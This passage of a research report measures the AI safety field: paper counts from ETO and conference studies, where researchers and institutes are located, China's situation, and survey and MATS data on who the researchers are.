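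Papers with a tracked connection increased 30-fold, from five to 150. Papers without one rose from four to 804, which accounts for 85% of the total increase. The dedicated organisations have grown quickly, but most of the growth in conference papers comes from outside them. This helps explain why the number of papers grew so much faster than McAleese's headcount.

"Outside" here means only that a paper lacks a visible tie to an organisation on the list. A doctoral student could have learned interpretability on a safety course, built on a safety lab's published tools, and still have no reason to acknowledge either. The study doesn't measure that kind of influence.

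Many of the other authors are probably at universities. ETO, a Georgetown observatory that defines safety broadly, lists the ten organisations with the most safety articles between 2019 and 2024. None of the ten is a dedicated safety organisation, and eight are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua with 588.

Companies publish less research than universities but devote a larger share of it to safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft with universities including Stanford and MIT, from January 2020 to March 2025. A paper with half its authors at a company counted as half a company paper. The universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability, which was 14% of their generative AI papers, and the companies produced 255, which was 20% of theirs.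 The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation.

Published papers also understate how much research companies do. Semafor's 2024 article *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* argued that after ChatGPT made AI a consumer business, big technology companies began to publish less and keep their breakthroughs to themselves.

It is harder to tell whether the newcomers share the dedicated community's aims. The creator of the database of 4,000 papers thinks that most of them are not substantive, and that researchers write them mainly to get novel, citable results that help their academic careers. The post has no data on motives, and a paper written to help a career can still contain a useful method. But if the complaint is even partly right, a 15-fold rise in papers is a poor measure of the field's progress. The conference study similarly recommends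 improving the quality and relevance of the research over simply increasing the number of papers.

### Why MATS comes out ahead of the labs

The ranking of organisations depends on how the study assigns credit. When it counts only the organisation that led each paper, MATS, the research fellowship, comes first with 48, followed by Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it counts any affiliation, the labs come first:

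| Lab | Papers with at least one affiliated author |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 |
| OpenAI | 74 |
| Anthropic | 51 |

The rules for naming a lead organisation favour MATS and Mila. A company gets the credit only if its own authors led the work, so a paper by several university authors and one DeepMind researcher doesn't count as a DeepMind paper. A fellowship counts as the host even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The researchers were deliberately lenient with non-commercial institutions, so Mila received credit for some papers that its members only co-authored or mentored.

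Counting by affiliation gives more weight to the labs because their staff often mentor or collaborate on projects led elsewhere. It better measures how many papers a lab contributed to, while the lead count comes closer to showing where the projects were based. No single organisation accounts for more than about 5% of the safety papers on either count. Open Philanthropy, the funder named most often, is acknowledged in 120 of them, also about 5%.

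### Wider counts of the literature

Juric and colleagues made the earliest of the broad counts, searching three academic databases in January 2020 for work published from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. They found that research activity had risen significantly since 2015, and that interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to the increase. Their search was very broad, and the journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. They also warned that many ideas in the field appeared only on blogs, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work.

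ETO's figures cover far more of the literature than the conference study does, including journals and preprints. Successive editions of ETO's figures overlap, so their totals cannot be added together.

| Period | AI safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | About 2% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | About 2% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (estimate) | 66% in the US, 365% in China | Nearly 3% (estimate) |

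The first two rows come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The 2019–2024 estimates are derived from other ETO figures. The 11,829 articles with an American author make up 21% of the safety total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine are roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about two million AI articles.

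Yearly output of AI safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, slightly more than quadrupling, or by about 33% a year. AI research as a whole grew by 121% over the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, or about 17% a year. Safety's share of each year's articles therefore almost doubled. The "about 2%" figure doesn't show this increase because it is a rounded average over six years.

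This is still much slower than the growth at the conferences. ETO's definition includes explainability, unwanted bias and ordinary robustness, which already had large literatures before chatbots, so its count starts from a higher base. Its total for all AI research also includes a lot of applied work, such as medical imaging, while much of the new research on language models appears at the conferences.

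ETO's parent, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, as Semafor reported. That funding is a reason to look closely at ETO's method. ETO staff labelled 2,806 titles and abstracts to build its classifier. When other researchers independently relabelled 256 of them using the same written definition, the labels agreed only 75% of the time. In tests on labelled articles, 73% of those the classifier marked as safety were safety articles, and it found 80% of all the safety articles, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

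False matches and missed articles nearly cancel out. If the same error rates held for the 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, about 33,000 would be correct and another 8,000 or so would be missing, for a true total near 41,000. But ETO drew some of its labelled articles from sources where safety work was common. About 98% of articles in AI research as a whole are about something else, so false matches could make up a larger share of the 45,000.

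The choice of definition can matter more than the classifier's mistakes. "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", a 2014 paper that helped introduce adversarial examples, showed that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier label photographs of a school bus and a white dog as ostriches. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes research on adversarial inputs, so a paper like this counts. Silva's rules would put it under reliability instead, because it concerns a narrow vision model. The Future of Life Institute's definition of existential safety research would probably exclude it too.

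The number of AI safety papers also depends on whether the count includes research on adversarial examples. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by their citations and found one cluster of 4,406 papers that dealt almost entirely with creating adversarial examples or defending against them. They judged about 96% of the cluster relevant to AI safety. Including this research can therefore add about 4,200 papers to a count, nearly twice as many as the conference study found in all its subfields over eight years.

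## In which countries and cities do AI safety researchers work?

The United States produces the most AI safety papers, and China comes second. Most of the large organisations dedicated to AI safety are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and counts of staff at dedicated organisations include very few people in China.

The best figures on papers by country come from ETO, which defines safety broadly. ETO assigns a paper to a country if at least one author works at an organisation there, so a paper by researchers in the United States and Japan counts once for each country.

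| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 |
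| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | under 100 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | under 100 |

The American lead is less secure than the six-year totals suggest, because China's output has grown faster. Over five years, the number of American safety articles grew 66%, or about 11% a year, while the Chinese number grew 365%, or 36% a year. If both countries grew steadily, the United States published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, and China would have narrowly overtaken it in 2025. This estimate is rough, partly because ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be incomplete.

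India grew fastest, from a very small base, and may have been third by 2024. But only 4% of its articles are highly cited, meaning that they are among the 10% most cited safety articles from their year. For the United States and China, the figure is about 14%. Singapore published too few articles to appear in the table, but 165 of them, more than one in six, are highly cited.

### Why the American share seems to have halved

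ETO has published very different American shares for overlapping periods:

| Period | United States | China | Europe | US share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | – | 30% |

The first row comes from ETO's 2024 post and the second from its follow-up a year later. Most of the steep fall in the American figure between the two rows probably comes from changes in the data.

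If each percentage is a share of all safety articles, the number with an American author rose from about 12,000 to 13,500, then fell to 11,829. The last period drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output was rising, so the total should have gone up, but it fell by almost 1,700. ETO must therefore have changed its records for the years that the last two periods share.

The most likely cause of the second drop is that ETO rebuilt its data on where authors work. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for matching authors to organisations and countries. The method added more than 3.5 million country labels but lowered some publication counts by correcting wrong labels. ETO dates this update to October 2025, before it released the 2019–2024 figures. ETO also stopped using the commercial index Web of Science, which removed about 7% of publications. It reports that this loss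 was fairly even across regions.

Two other explanations fit less well. One is a new safety classifier, but none appears in ETO's change log. The other is a change of denominator, such as starting to include papers with no known country. That would have lowered China's share too, but that share is 12% in all three editions. China's true share would have had to almost double over the same few years to hide the effect.

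Missing affiliations may explain more of the decline, including the earlier drop from 40% to 30%. ETO includes a paper in its overall total even when it can't tell where the paper's authors work, but warns that the country figures may omit such papers. Many papers seem to be affected. The ten countries in the table have 31,796 articles between them, or 57% of the estimated 56,000, even though some papers count for two or more countries. It would take another 26 countries that each published as much as Japan to account for the rest.

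The records for well-known papers are probably more complete, since the ten leading countries' counts of highly cited articles add up to 74% of the total. The United States has 30% of the highly cited articles. It has 37% of all articles credited to the ten countries in the first table. The true American share therefore seems more likely to be about a third than 21%.

### Where the dedicated jobs are

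Counting each main employer's staff at its headquarters gives a rough geographic breakdown of McAleese's 2025 headcount. London has 174 FTEs across the UK AI Security Institute (75), Google DeepMind (40), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and Apollo Research (19). The Bay Area has 160 across Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29), OpenAI (25), MATS (20), CHAI (10) and MIRI's remaining staff (5). Each total is about 15% of the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate and excludes smaller groups.

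London's narrow lead is unreliable because Google DeepMind has safety researchers in California, Anthropic has an office in London, and McAleese probably undercounted the labs. Using Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff for Anthropic would by itself raise the Bay Area total to 239.

Safety jobs are distributed differently from safety papers. Britain has about a fifth as many safety papers as the United States, but London rivals the Bay Area as a place to work on safety full-time. Germany is third for papers, but none of the eight largest employers in McAleese's count is German. China has more than half as many papers as the United States, but only one entry in McAleese's technical table.

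These differences come mostly from university departments and industrial companies, which ETO's paper count includes but McAleese's count does not. The Technical University of Munich has 340 articles in ETO's data, and Robert Bosch, a German company that makes car parts, has 93. A researcher who tests whether a car's vision system works in fog can easily meet ETO's definition without having any connection to AI safety organizations such as Anthropic.

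Oxford and Cambridge, which had two of the field's main institutes in 2015, are now less central. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, became independent in 2021 and later moved its main office to London. The UK AI Security Institute also recruited senior people from Oxford. Cambridge still has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre.

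Policy researchers have good reason to work near a government. In Washington they work at think tanks, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in the federal government's small AI standards centre. In Brussels the main employer is the European AI Office, and groups such as the Centre for Future Generations are based nearby.

### Governments as employers

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies responsible for reducing risks from AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had launched one, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

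The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a government creating safety jobs. Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it tests leading models before companies release them and researches how to make them safer. An early description by the institute mentions "over 30 technical staff". By 2026 it had more than 100, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. McAleese put its technical staff at 50 in September 2025, so he either counted too few people or counted them while the institute was hiring rapidly.

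Many of the institute's senior staff came from elsewhere in the field. The chief scientist and the research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the chief technology officer had run OpenAI's governance team. Because some of the institute's 100 technical staff already worked in AI safety, it has added fewer than 100 researchers to the field.

The AI Security Institute calls itself the "largest and best-funded team" of its kind in an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The claim about funding, at least, seems right. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts the institute's yearly budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to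 guard against AI risks*.

The AI Security Institute also influences where people outside its own staff work. It is distributing more than £15 million in research grants, and in February 2026 it announced 60 alignment projects. It provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose contributors included people from Apollo Research, Maastricht University and Concordia AI in Beijing. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings and evaluation practices with its Australian counterpart.

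Most other countries have not copied the British model. Canada, France and India gave the task to networks of existing organisations, as Singer and colleagues explain. A network can start quickly and draw on people who already know the subject, but it may not create many jobs. Some institutes concentrate on privacy, bias or harmful content, and neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when announcing its institute in January 2025. The existence of ten institutes is therefore a poor guide to how many people governments employ to work on catastrophic risks.

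Government jobs also depend on politics. The American AI Safety Institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under an administration that has emphasised AI's opportunities over its dangers.

### China has many papers and few dedicated jobs

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2021, an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. Research on these risks had increased noticeably by 2023, when Chinese academics joined foreign scientists in signing a public statement that AI could cause human extinction. Chinese teams wrote surveys of alignment methods and built SALAD-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a language model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

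The amount of this research depends heavily on how it is defined. Concordia AI's report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models, or about 180 a year, and 11 research groups wrote a large part of them. ETO, using a broad definition, counts more than 1,100 Chinese papers a year on average.

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the most important academic centre, with 145 highly cited safety articles, the most of any organisation in ETO's data. Its professors include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He has warned at a major Chinese AI conference that advanced AI could eliminate humanity.

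Tsinghua is also at the centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the state institutes. CnAISDA brings together universities, research centres and bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, although several of its members do.

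One of those members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a government think tank. Its testing platform checks for gender bias, violent content and threats to "public order and morality" (Elmgren and Guest, 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*). This is safety work under a broad definition, but much of it has little to do with the dangers Yao has in mind. Other Chinese evaluations do cover those dangers, for example by testing whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals.

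The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does similar work for the city. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on extinction risk. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, in 2026 the institute released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and researchers at Tsinghua and the technology company Ant Group published a security framework for it.

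Concordia AI is one of the few independent Chinese organisations that work mainly on AI safety. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes it as a social enterprise in Beijing. It publishes a regular newsletter in English, and in July 2026 it released a new edition of its report on AI safety in China. Five days later it launched the second version of a platform that monitors risks from frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

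ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) argues that a Chinese graduate who cares about AI risk has almost no career path at home outside a badly funded doctorate or a handful of posts. The same person could find a well-paid job in San Francisco, Washington or London. The largest Chinese institutions with safety teams are government bodies or have government backing, and safety is only one of their tasks. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to being an exception. It has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese work on frontier safety, but it also develops its own language models.

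According to ChinaTalk, funding limits independent AI safety work in China more than attitudes do. Chinese law requires charities to work under Communist Party leadership, and foreign non-profits must register an office or find an approved Chinese partner. An American foundation therefore can't easily fund an independent safety group in Beijing. The author met people there who wanted to do this work full-time, which supports this explanation, but attitudes probably matter too. Singer and colleagues think that the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a role in international discussions, and that its immediate priority at home is economic growth.

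### The rest of the world

Local AI safety groups are spread more widely than AI safety papers or jobs. *Worldwide AI Safety Community*, a list by the local group Sri Lanka AI SGE, includes at least 77 groups: 25 or more in Europe, 18 in North America, 12 in Africa, 10 in Asia-Pacific, 8 in Latin America and 4 in the Middle East. Of these, 44% are outside Europe and North America.

The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of people. The list gives no membership figures, and it describes the groups in South Africa and the United Arab Emirates as publishing articles and other material but not running courses for cohorts of students. It is also self-published by a group with an interest in showing a worldwide movement. Still, it shows where people have started groups.

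Several of these groups adapt the subject to local conditions. Antoan.ai publishes in Vietnamese and English. BAISH in Argentina works with universities and is recommended in the list as a model for courses and reading groups. AI Safety East Africa focuses on community and inclusion. These groups can introduce newcomers to the field, but few of their members probably have paid research jobs nearby.

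In much of Asia and the Pacific, governments and universities provide the more established positions. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, and Singapore made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute the same year. The university has 75 highly cited safety articles in ETO's data, almost half of Singapore's total, and is the only university outside the United States and China among the ten organisations with the most. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, later than most rich countries. Australian researchers had already published 1,186 safety articles, 19% of which are highly cited.

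India has a national AI safety institute, a growing safety group and many papers, but few dedicated research jobs in English-language lists. The institute is a network of existing organisations, so it may not add many jobs.

Canada also has strong universities and few dedicated organisations. Mila in Montreal came just behind MATS in the three-conference study's ranking of lead organisations. Most of continental Europe outside Brussels is similar. Germany, France and Italy together have almost twice as many safety articles as Britain, but many of their authors probably work on reliability in ordinary university departments.

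### Why China and poorer countries are hard to count

ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract. It and many other organisations outside China have also lost some of their access to Chinese journals, so its corpus now contains relatively few articles in Chinese. The true Chinese total must be higher than 6,772, and China's share, which appears steady at 12%, could have risen if the missing journals contained much safety research.

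Chinese staff are even harder to count, partly because McAleese searched in English. CnAISDA would add almost nobody to a headcount because its experts already work at Tsinghua, CAICT and similar institutions. Shanghai AI Lab also builds models, so its safety staff are as hard to count as those at the frontier labs.

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so a Chinese "AI safety" programme may deal with data leaks or politically sensitive output as well as loss of control. Counting every organisation that uses the word would make the field look too large.

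The main difficulty for Africa, Latin America and much of South Asia is that many organisations are small. ETO can't identify a country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its database. It looks for each organisation in a public registry of research institutions, then uses its own model if it doesn't find a match. A new non-profit in Nairobi seems much more likely to be missing from the registry than a large university, though ETO doesn't publish the failure rate by region. McAleese's search would also miss a group that has no website or writes only in Spanish.

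These gaps probably don't change where most of the jobs are. Dedicated safety groups mostly want to recruit and raise money abroad, so they have a reason to publish a website in English. Ten more Chinese groups the size of Yaodong Yang's would add 100 people to McAleese's total, but China would still have fewer people than either London or the Bay Area. The error could be much larger for people who work on safety part-time in universities and companies.

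### Should the field be less concentrated?

Researchers move to the Bay Area and London mainly because the employers are there. The labs hold the most capable models and control who may study them before release. The UK institute has pre-release access to models through agreements with the companies, and it also has priority use of government computers. A researcher in Buenos Aires can do a lot with open models but usually can't examine unreleased ones.

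Newcomers move to the San Francisco Bay Area because mentors work there. MATS runs its main programme in Berkeley, near many of the researchers who supervise its fellows. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has its headquarters in San Francisco. Each new organisation makes the area more attractive to the next, because staff can change jobs without moving and founders can recruit people they already know.

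Visa restrictions limit this concentration. The United States caps the number of H-1B visas companies can obtain for skilled foreign workers each year, although universities are exempt. Someone who can't get a visa to work at a Californian lab may go to London instead, work remotely or leave the field. A group in their own country can at least give them colleagues and some experience, which is one of the better practical arguments for having more such groups.

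Another argument for having safety researchers in more countries is that governments outside Britain and the United States will make their own decisions about AI, and they are more likely to listen to local experts who know the country's laws and institutions. This applies most strongly to China, where companies train some of the world's most capable models. Safety researchers in Berkeley cannot replace Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi, who have standing with Chinese officials. Singer and colleagues credit people like them with bringing the idea of a safety institute to China after taking part in meetings abroad.

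This history also gives some support for concentrating research in a few places. The idea spread from Bletchley Park because Britain already had an institute to copy, with enough staff and money to be taken seriously. If Britain had divided the same budget among twenty universities, it might have funded as much research but would have found it much harder to test a company's model in the few weeks before release. Small groups far from the main centres can also struggle to find anyone qualified to supervise technical work.

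Concentration also risks making the field dependent on a few institutions. Oxford lost one of the field's oldest institutes after a dispute between the institute and the university, and a single American administration could close or redirect a government centre. Researchers who live in the same city and hope to work for the same three or four labs may also become reluctant to criticise those labs. ChinaTalk argues that independent organisations let young researchers spend years on an idea that neither a government nor a frontier lab yet considers important.

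The case for spreading AI safety researchers across more countries and cities is strongest for policy work in countries that will regulate or build advanced AI, and for research that needs only public models. Testing unreleased systems depends on access to a handful of companies, so the case is weakest there.

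## Who are the people in the community?

In surveys up to 2024, technical AI safety researchers were mostly young and male, which fits the usual picture of them. Effective altruism was an important route into the field, though the surveys probably exaggerate its importance. Researchers are also usually assumed to have studied computer science, but there is little evidence on this. Among people who gave their gender when applying to the MATS research fellowship, the share of women rose from 24% for winter 2024–25 to 31% for summer 2026.

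Most of the figures come from three surveys and the records of MATS. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, and *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes the respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Asya) gives results from a similar survey in 2023. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists in early 2024 and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

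| Source | Date | People covered | How they came to be included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 2020 | About a tenth as many as took that year's EA Survey, a large survey of effective altruists | The funder invited them, mostly because it or its advisers knew them |
| Asya | 2023 | 329 | They worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks, including AI |
| AE Studio | 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists | They answered posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum |
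| MATS alumni survey | 2024 | 72 | They were the 46% of alumni from the first four programmes who replied |
| MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* | Winter 2024–25 to summer 2026 | 3,435 | They applied to MATS and gave their gender |

### Who the surveys reach

All three surveys mainly reached people already close to the community. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through the two forums, so a robustness researcher who reads neither had little chance of taking part. It also promised to donate $40 for each eligible response, which probably appealed most to people who already cared about effective giving. Respondents named employers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. No one named Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, two of the largest employers in McAleese's 2025 count, although some respondents chose not to name an employer.

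The survey's 125 researchers are a respectable sample of the dedicated community, equal to about a fifth of the technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. But the survey did not cover governance staff, who make up much of the field. It also provides almost no information about the people who write most safety papers, since only 16% of the safety papers at the 2026 conferences had a visible tie to a safety organisation or funder. These people could be older, or have no interest in effective altruism, and the survey would not show it.

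Open Philanthropy's surveys are more circular. According to Rose, for its 2020 survey it chose people it expected to do a lot of good and whose careers had probably changed direction recently. A funder is especially likely to know people who have been through programmes it pays for, so its surveys will tend to show that those programmes matter.

MATS's records include everyone who applied, whether or not they read the forums. These records are the best source for 2025 and 2026, but they describe people trying to enter the field. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers.

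### Age and experience

Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. The researchers were also newer to their subject. About 40% had been involved for at least two years, compared with 65% of the effective altruists.

The 40% share of respondents with at least two years' experience is surprisingly low. By McAleese's counts, technical staff grew by 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, if nobody left, 63% of them would have at least two years' experience. The field would have to grow by about 58% a year for the share to be only 40%. Turnover may explain part of the gap, but the survey probably also attracted many newcomers, including people from MATS and AI Safety Camp, another training programme. Researchers in the field as a whole may therefore be somewhat older than the survey suggests.

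Even so, 18% of the researchers said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. That share is high but plausible, because more than half of the technical organisations in McAleese's count have five or fewer staff, and an organisation that small can easily have two leaders.

Many people enter the field as students. In winter 2023–24, 48% of the 63 MATS participants were studying for a degree. Asya collected career stories from eight people whose work she considers especially valuable, and all eight were teenagers or at university when they came across the ideas that drew them in. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

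### Gender

AE Studio found almost nine men for every woman among alignment researchers, compared with about two among effective altruists. The researchers included only a dozen or so women, so a few more responses could have changed their ratio noticeably. It is still consistent with figures from MATS for winter 2023–24, which show four men for every woman among the newcomers taking part and 12 among their more senior mentors.

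MATS's applicants have since become less male:

| Programme | Applicants who gave their gender | Share who were women | Men per woman | Men who met the mentors' bar | Women who met the mentors' bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 24% | 3.0 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 2.6 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 700 | 29% | 2.4 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 2.1 | 8.3% | 7.0% |

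Across the four programmes, mentors considered 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants good enough to take on, though MATS had to estimate this from other data for the first two programmes. The gender imbalance among them therefore comes almost entirely from who applies. About 40% of applicants have no gender on record, which could distort the trend if men and women differed in their willingness to answer.

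The change may have begun earlier. MATS reported that the number of men per woman among its applicants fell from 4.6 for winter 2023–24 to 2.6 for summer 2024, and suggested that the field's newcomers were changing quickly. But MATS left summer 2024 out of its 2026 analysis, saying it had not collected demographic data that season, so the 2.6 is hard to rely on, and the steady fall since then is better evidence of the change.

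Men and women also tend to choose different subjects. Among 719 applicants from 2024, interpretability skewed most towards men and AI governance most towards women. MATS thought this might be because men made up about 80% of those in software engineering and physics, while women made up about 60% of those in the humanities. Since so many people in the field work on policy, its overall ratio of men to women is probably lower than AE Studio's nine to one.

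### Education, nationality and earlier work

The people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020 were highly educated. Rose reports that 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities. 44% had attended one as undergraduates, compared with roughly 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, which covered the wider effective altruism movement.

Early MATS alumni had fewer advanced degrees. Among the 72 who answered the MATS survey in 2024, the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 40%, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. This 20% is not comparable with the 39% above, which includes people who had not yet finished their doctorates.

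Applicants to MATS seem to have become more qualified up to winter 2025–26, though MATS itself concluded the opposite. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share with doctoral-level education rises from 20% for summer 2024 to 28% for winter 2025–26, while the share with a bachelor's degree falls from 44% to 35%. The reported doctoral share then drops to 8% for summer 2026, but that season's percentages add up to only 75%, while those for every earlier season add up to about 100%. The actual doctoral share would have kept rising only if more than four-fifths of the missing quarter had doctoral-level education, so it is unclear whether it rose or fell. Such a steep drop looks more like a data problem than a sudden loss of interest among people with doctorates.

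The evidence that people in the community come from computer science is weaker. Rose found that 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but this includes biologists and engineers as well as computer scientists. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, was doing a doctorate in physics when he became interested in AI risk, and Hobbhahn studied both cognitive science and computer science. One respondent told AE Studio that computer scientists who knew little about human nature dominated alignment. That may be true of technical alignment, but it is one person's impression.

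People's earlier jobs vary too, although many join before they have had a career. Of the eight people in Asya's stories, one had been a web developer and another had acted in film and television before making videos for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity.

Nationality is the hardest characteristic to measure. AE Studio asked researchers about geography, but Berg, who worked on the survey, said the published results include little about it. Where people studied gives a rough hint. In 2020, 8% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had been undergraduates at Oxford, 8% at Cambridge and 7% at MIT, a large share for three universities in two countries. But universities attract foreign students, and a funder based in San Francisco will mostly know people in English-speaking countries. MATS records applicants' race, but says the groups are too small and too many answers are missing to draw much from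 the results.

### Ties to effective altruism and the rationalist community

The 2023 survey is the best evidence on how people came to the field. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without choosing from a menu, and Asya sorted the answers into groups. These are some of the results:

| Influence | Share who listed it | Respondents (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
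| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| The philosopher William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 5% | 15 |
| The blogger Scott Alexander's writing | 3% | 9 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Between 20% and 32% of respondents listed 80,000 Hours or an Effective Altruism Global conference, depending on how many listed both. Effective altruism's influence was probably wider, because some university groups are part of the movement, while others are about AI safety. The rationalist community played a smaller part, with at most 19% listing Yudkowsky, Lightcone or Alexander.

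These figures show what influenced people, not what they now belong to. Someone can join an effective altruism group for its AI reading list and never think of themselves as an effective altruist. The survey also covered all catastrophic risks, so it includes people who do not work on AI.

Asya works on the team that funds many of these programmes, and she uses the survey to argue that more people should work on them. She reports that 60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation her team was funding. Respondents volunteered these answers rather than choosing them from a list, which makes them more convincing. But the selection problem remains, because people who entered the field without such programmes were less likely to receive the survey.

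The ranking is also getting old. MATS had about 160 alumni in total by the end of summer 2023 and has since had about 120 participants in a single programme, so it would probably place higher today. Field-builders Chin and Rodskog (2026) still cite the result as a reason to start more groups in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*.

Ties to the community may also help people get in. MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other kind of reference. Such references were only modestly related to how mentors later rated participants, and other parts of the application explained most of that relationship. This could mean that mentors favour people with connections, or that people with relevant experience tend to have worked for someone in the field.

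Alignment researchers also differ from effective altruists in their politics and values. In 2024, about 55% of the researchers in AE Studio's survey called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. The researchers placed less weight on compassion as a moral value and more on liberty. Both groups had very few conservatives, with only four among the researchers.

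### What members believe

Alignment researchers generally told AE Studio that current research was not on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They also thought existing projects left many plausible approaches unexplored. They considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising areas and theoretical work the least promising. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

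The survey also asked researchers to guess what their colleagues thought. They judged the popularity of research directions well, but misjudged the community on two important questions. Most did not expect AGI within five years, yet they thought most of their colleagues did. They also expected their colleagues to see safety and capabilities research as incompatible, but most did not. A newcomer could easily have felt pressure to agree with a consensus that did not exist. These answers date from early 2024, and views on timing have probably changed since then because AI has advanced so much.

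There is more dispute about whether effective altruists as a whole care most about AI. The 250 effective altruists in AE Studio's sample rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected the opposite. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs the much larger EA Survey, objected that the movement is divided. The most engaged members and the more than 800 respondents who worked directly on a cause put AI risk and biosecurity first, while less engaged members leaned towards global poverty.

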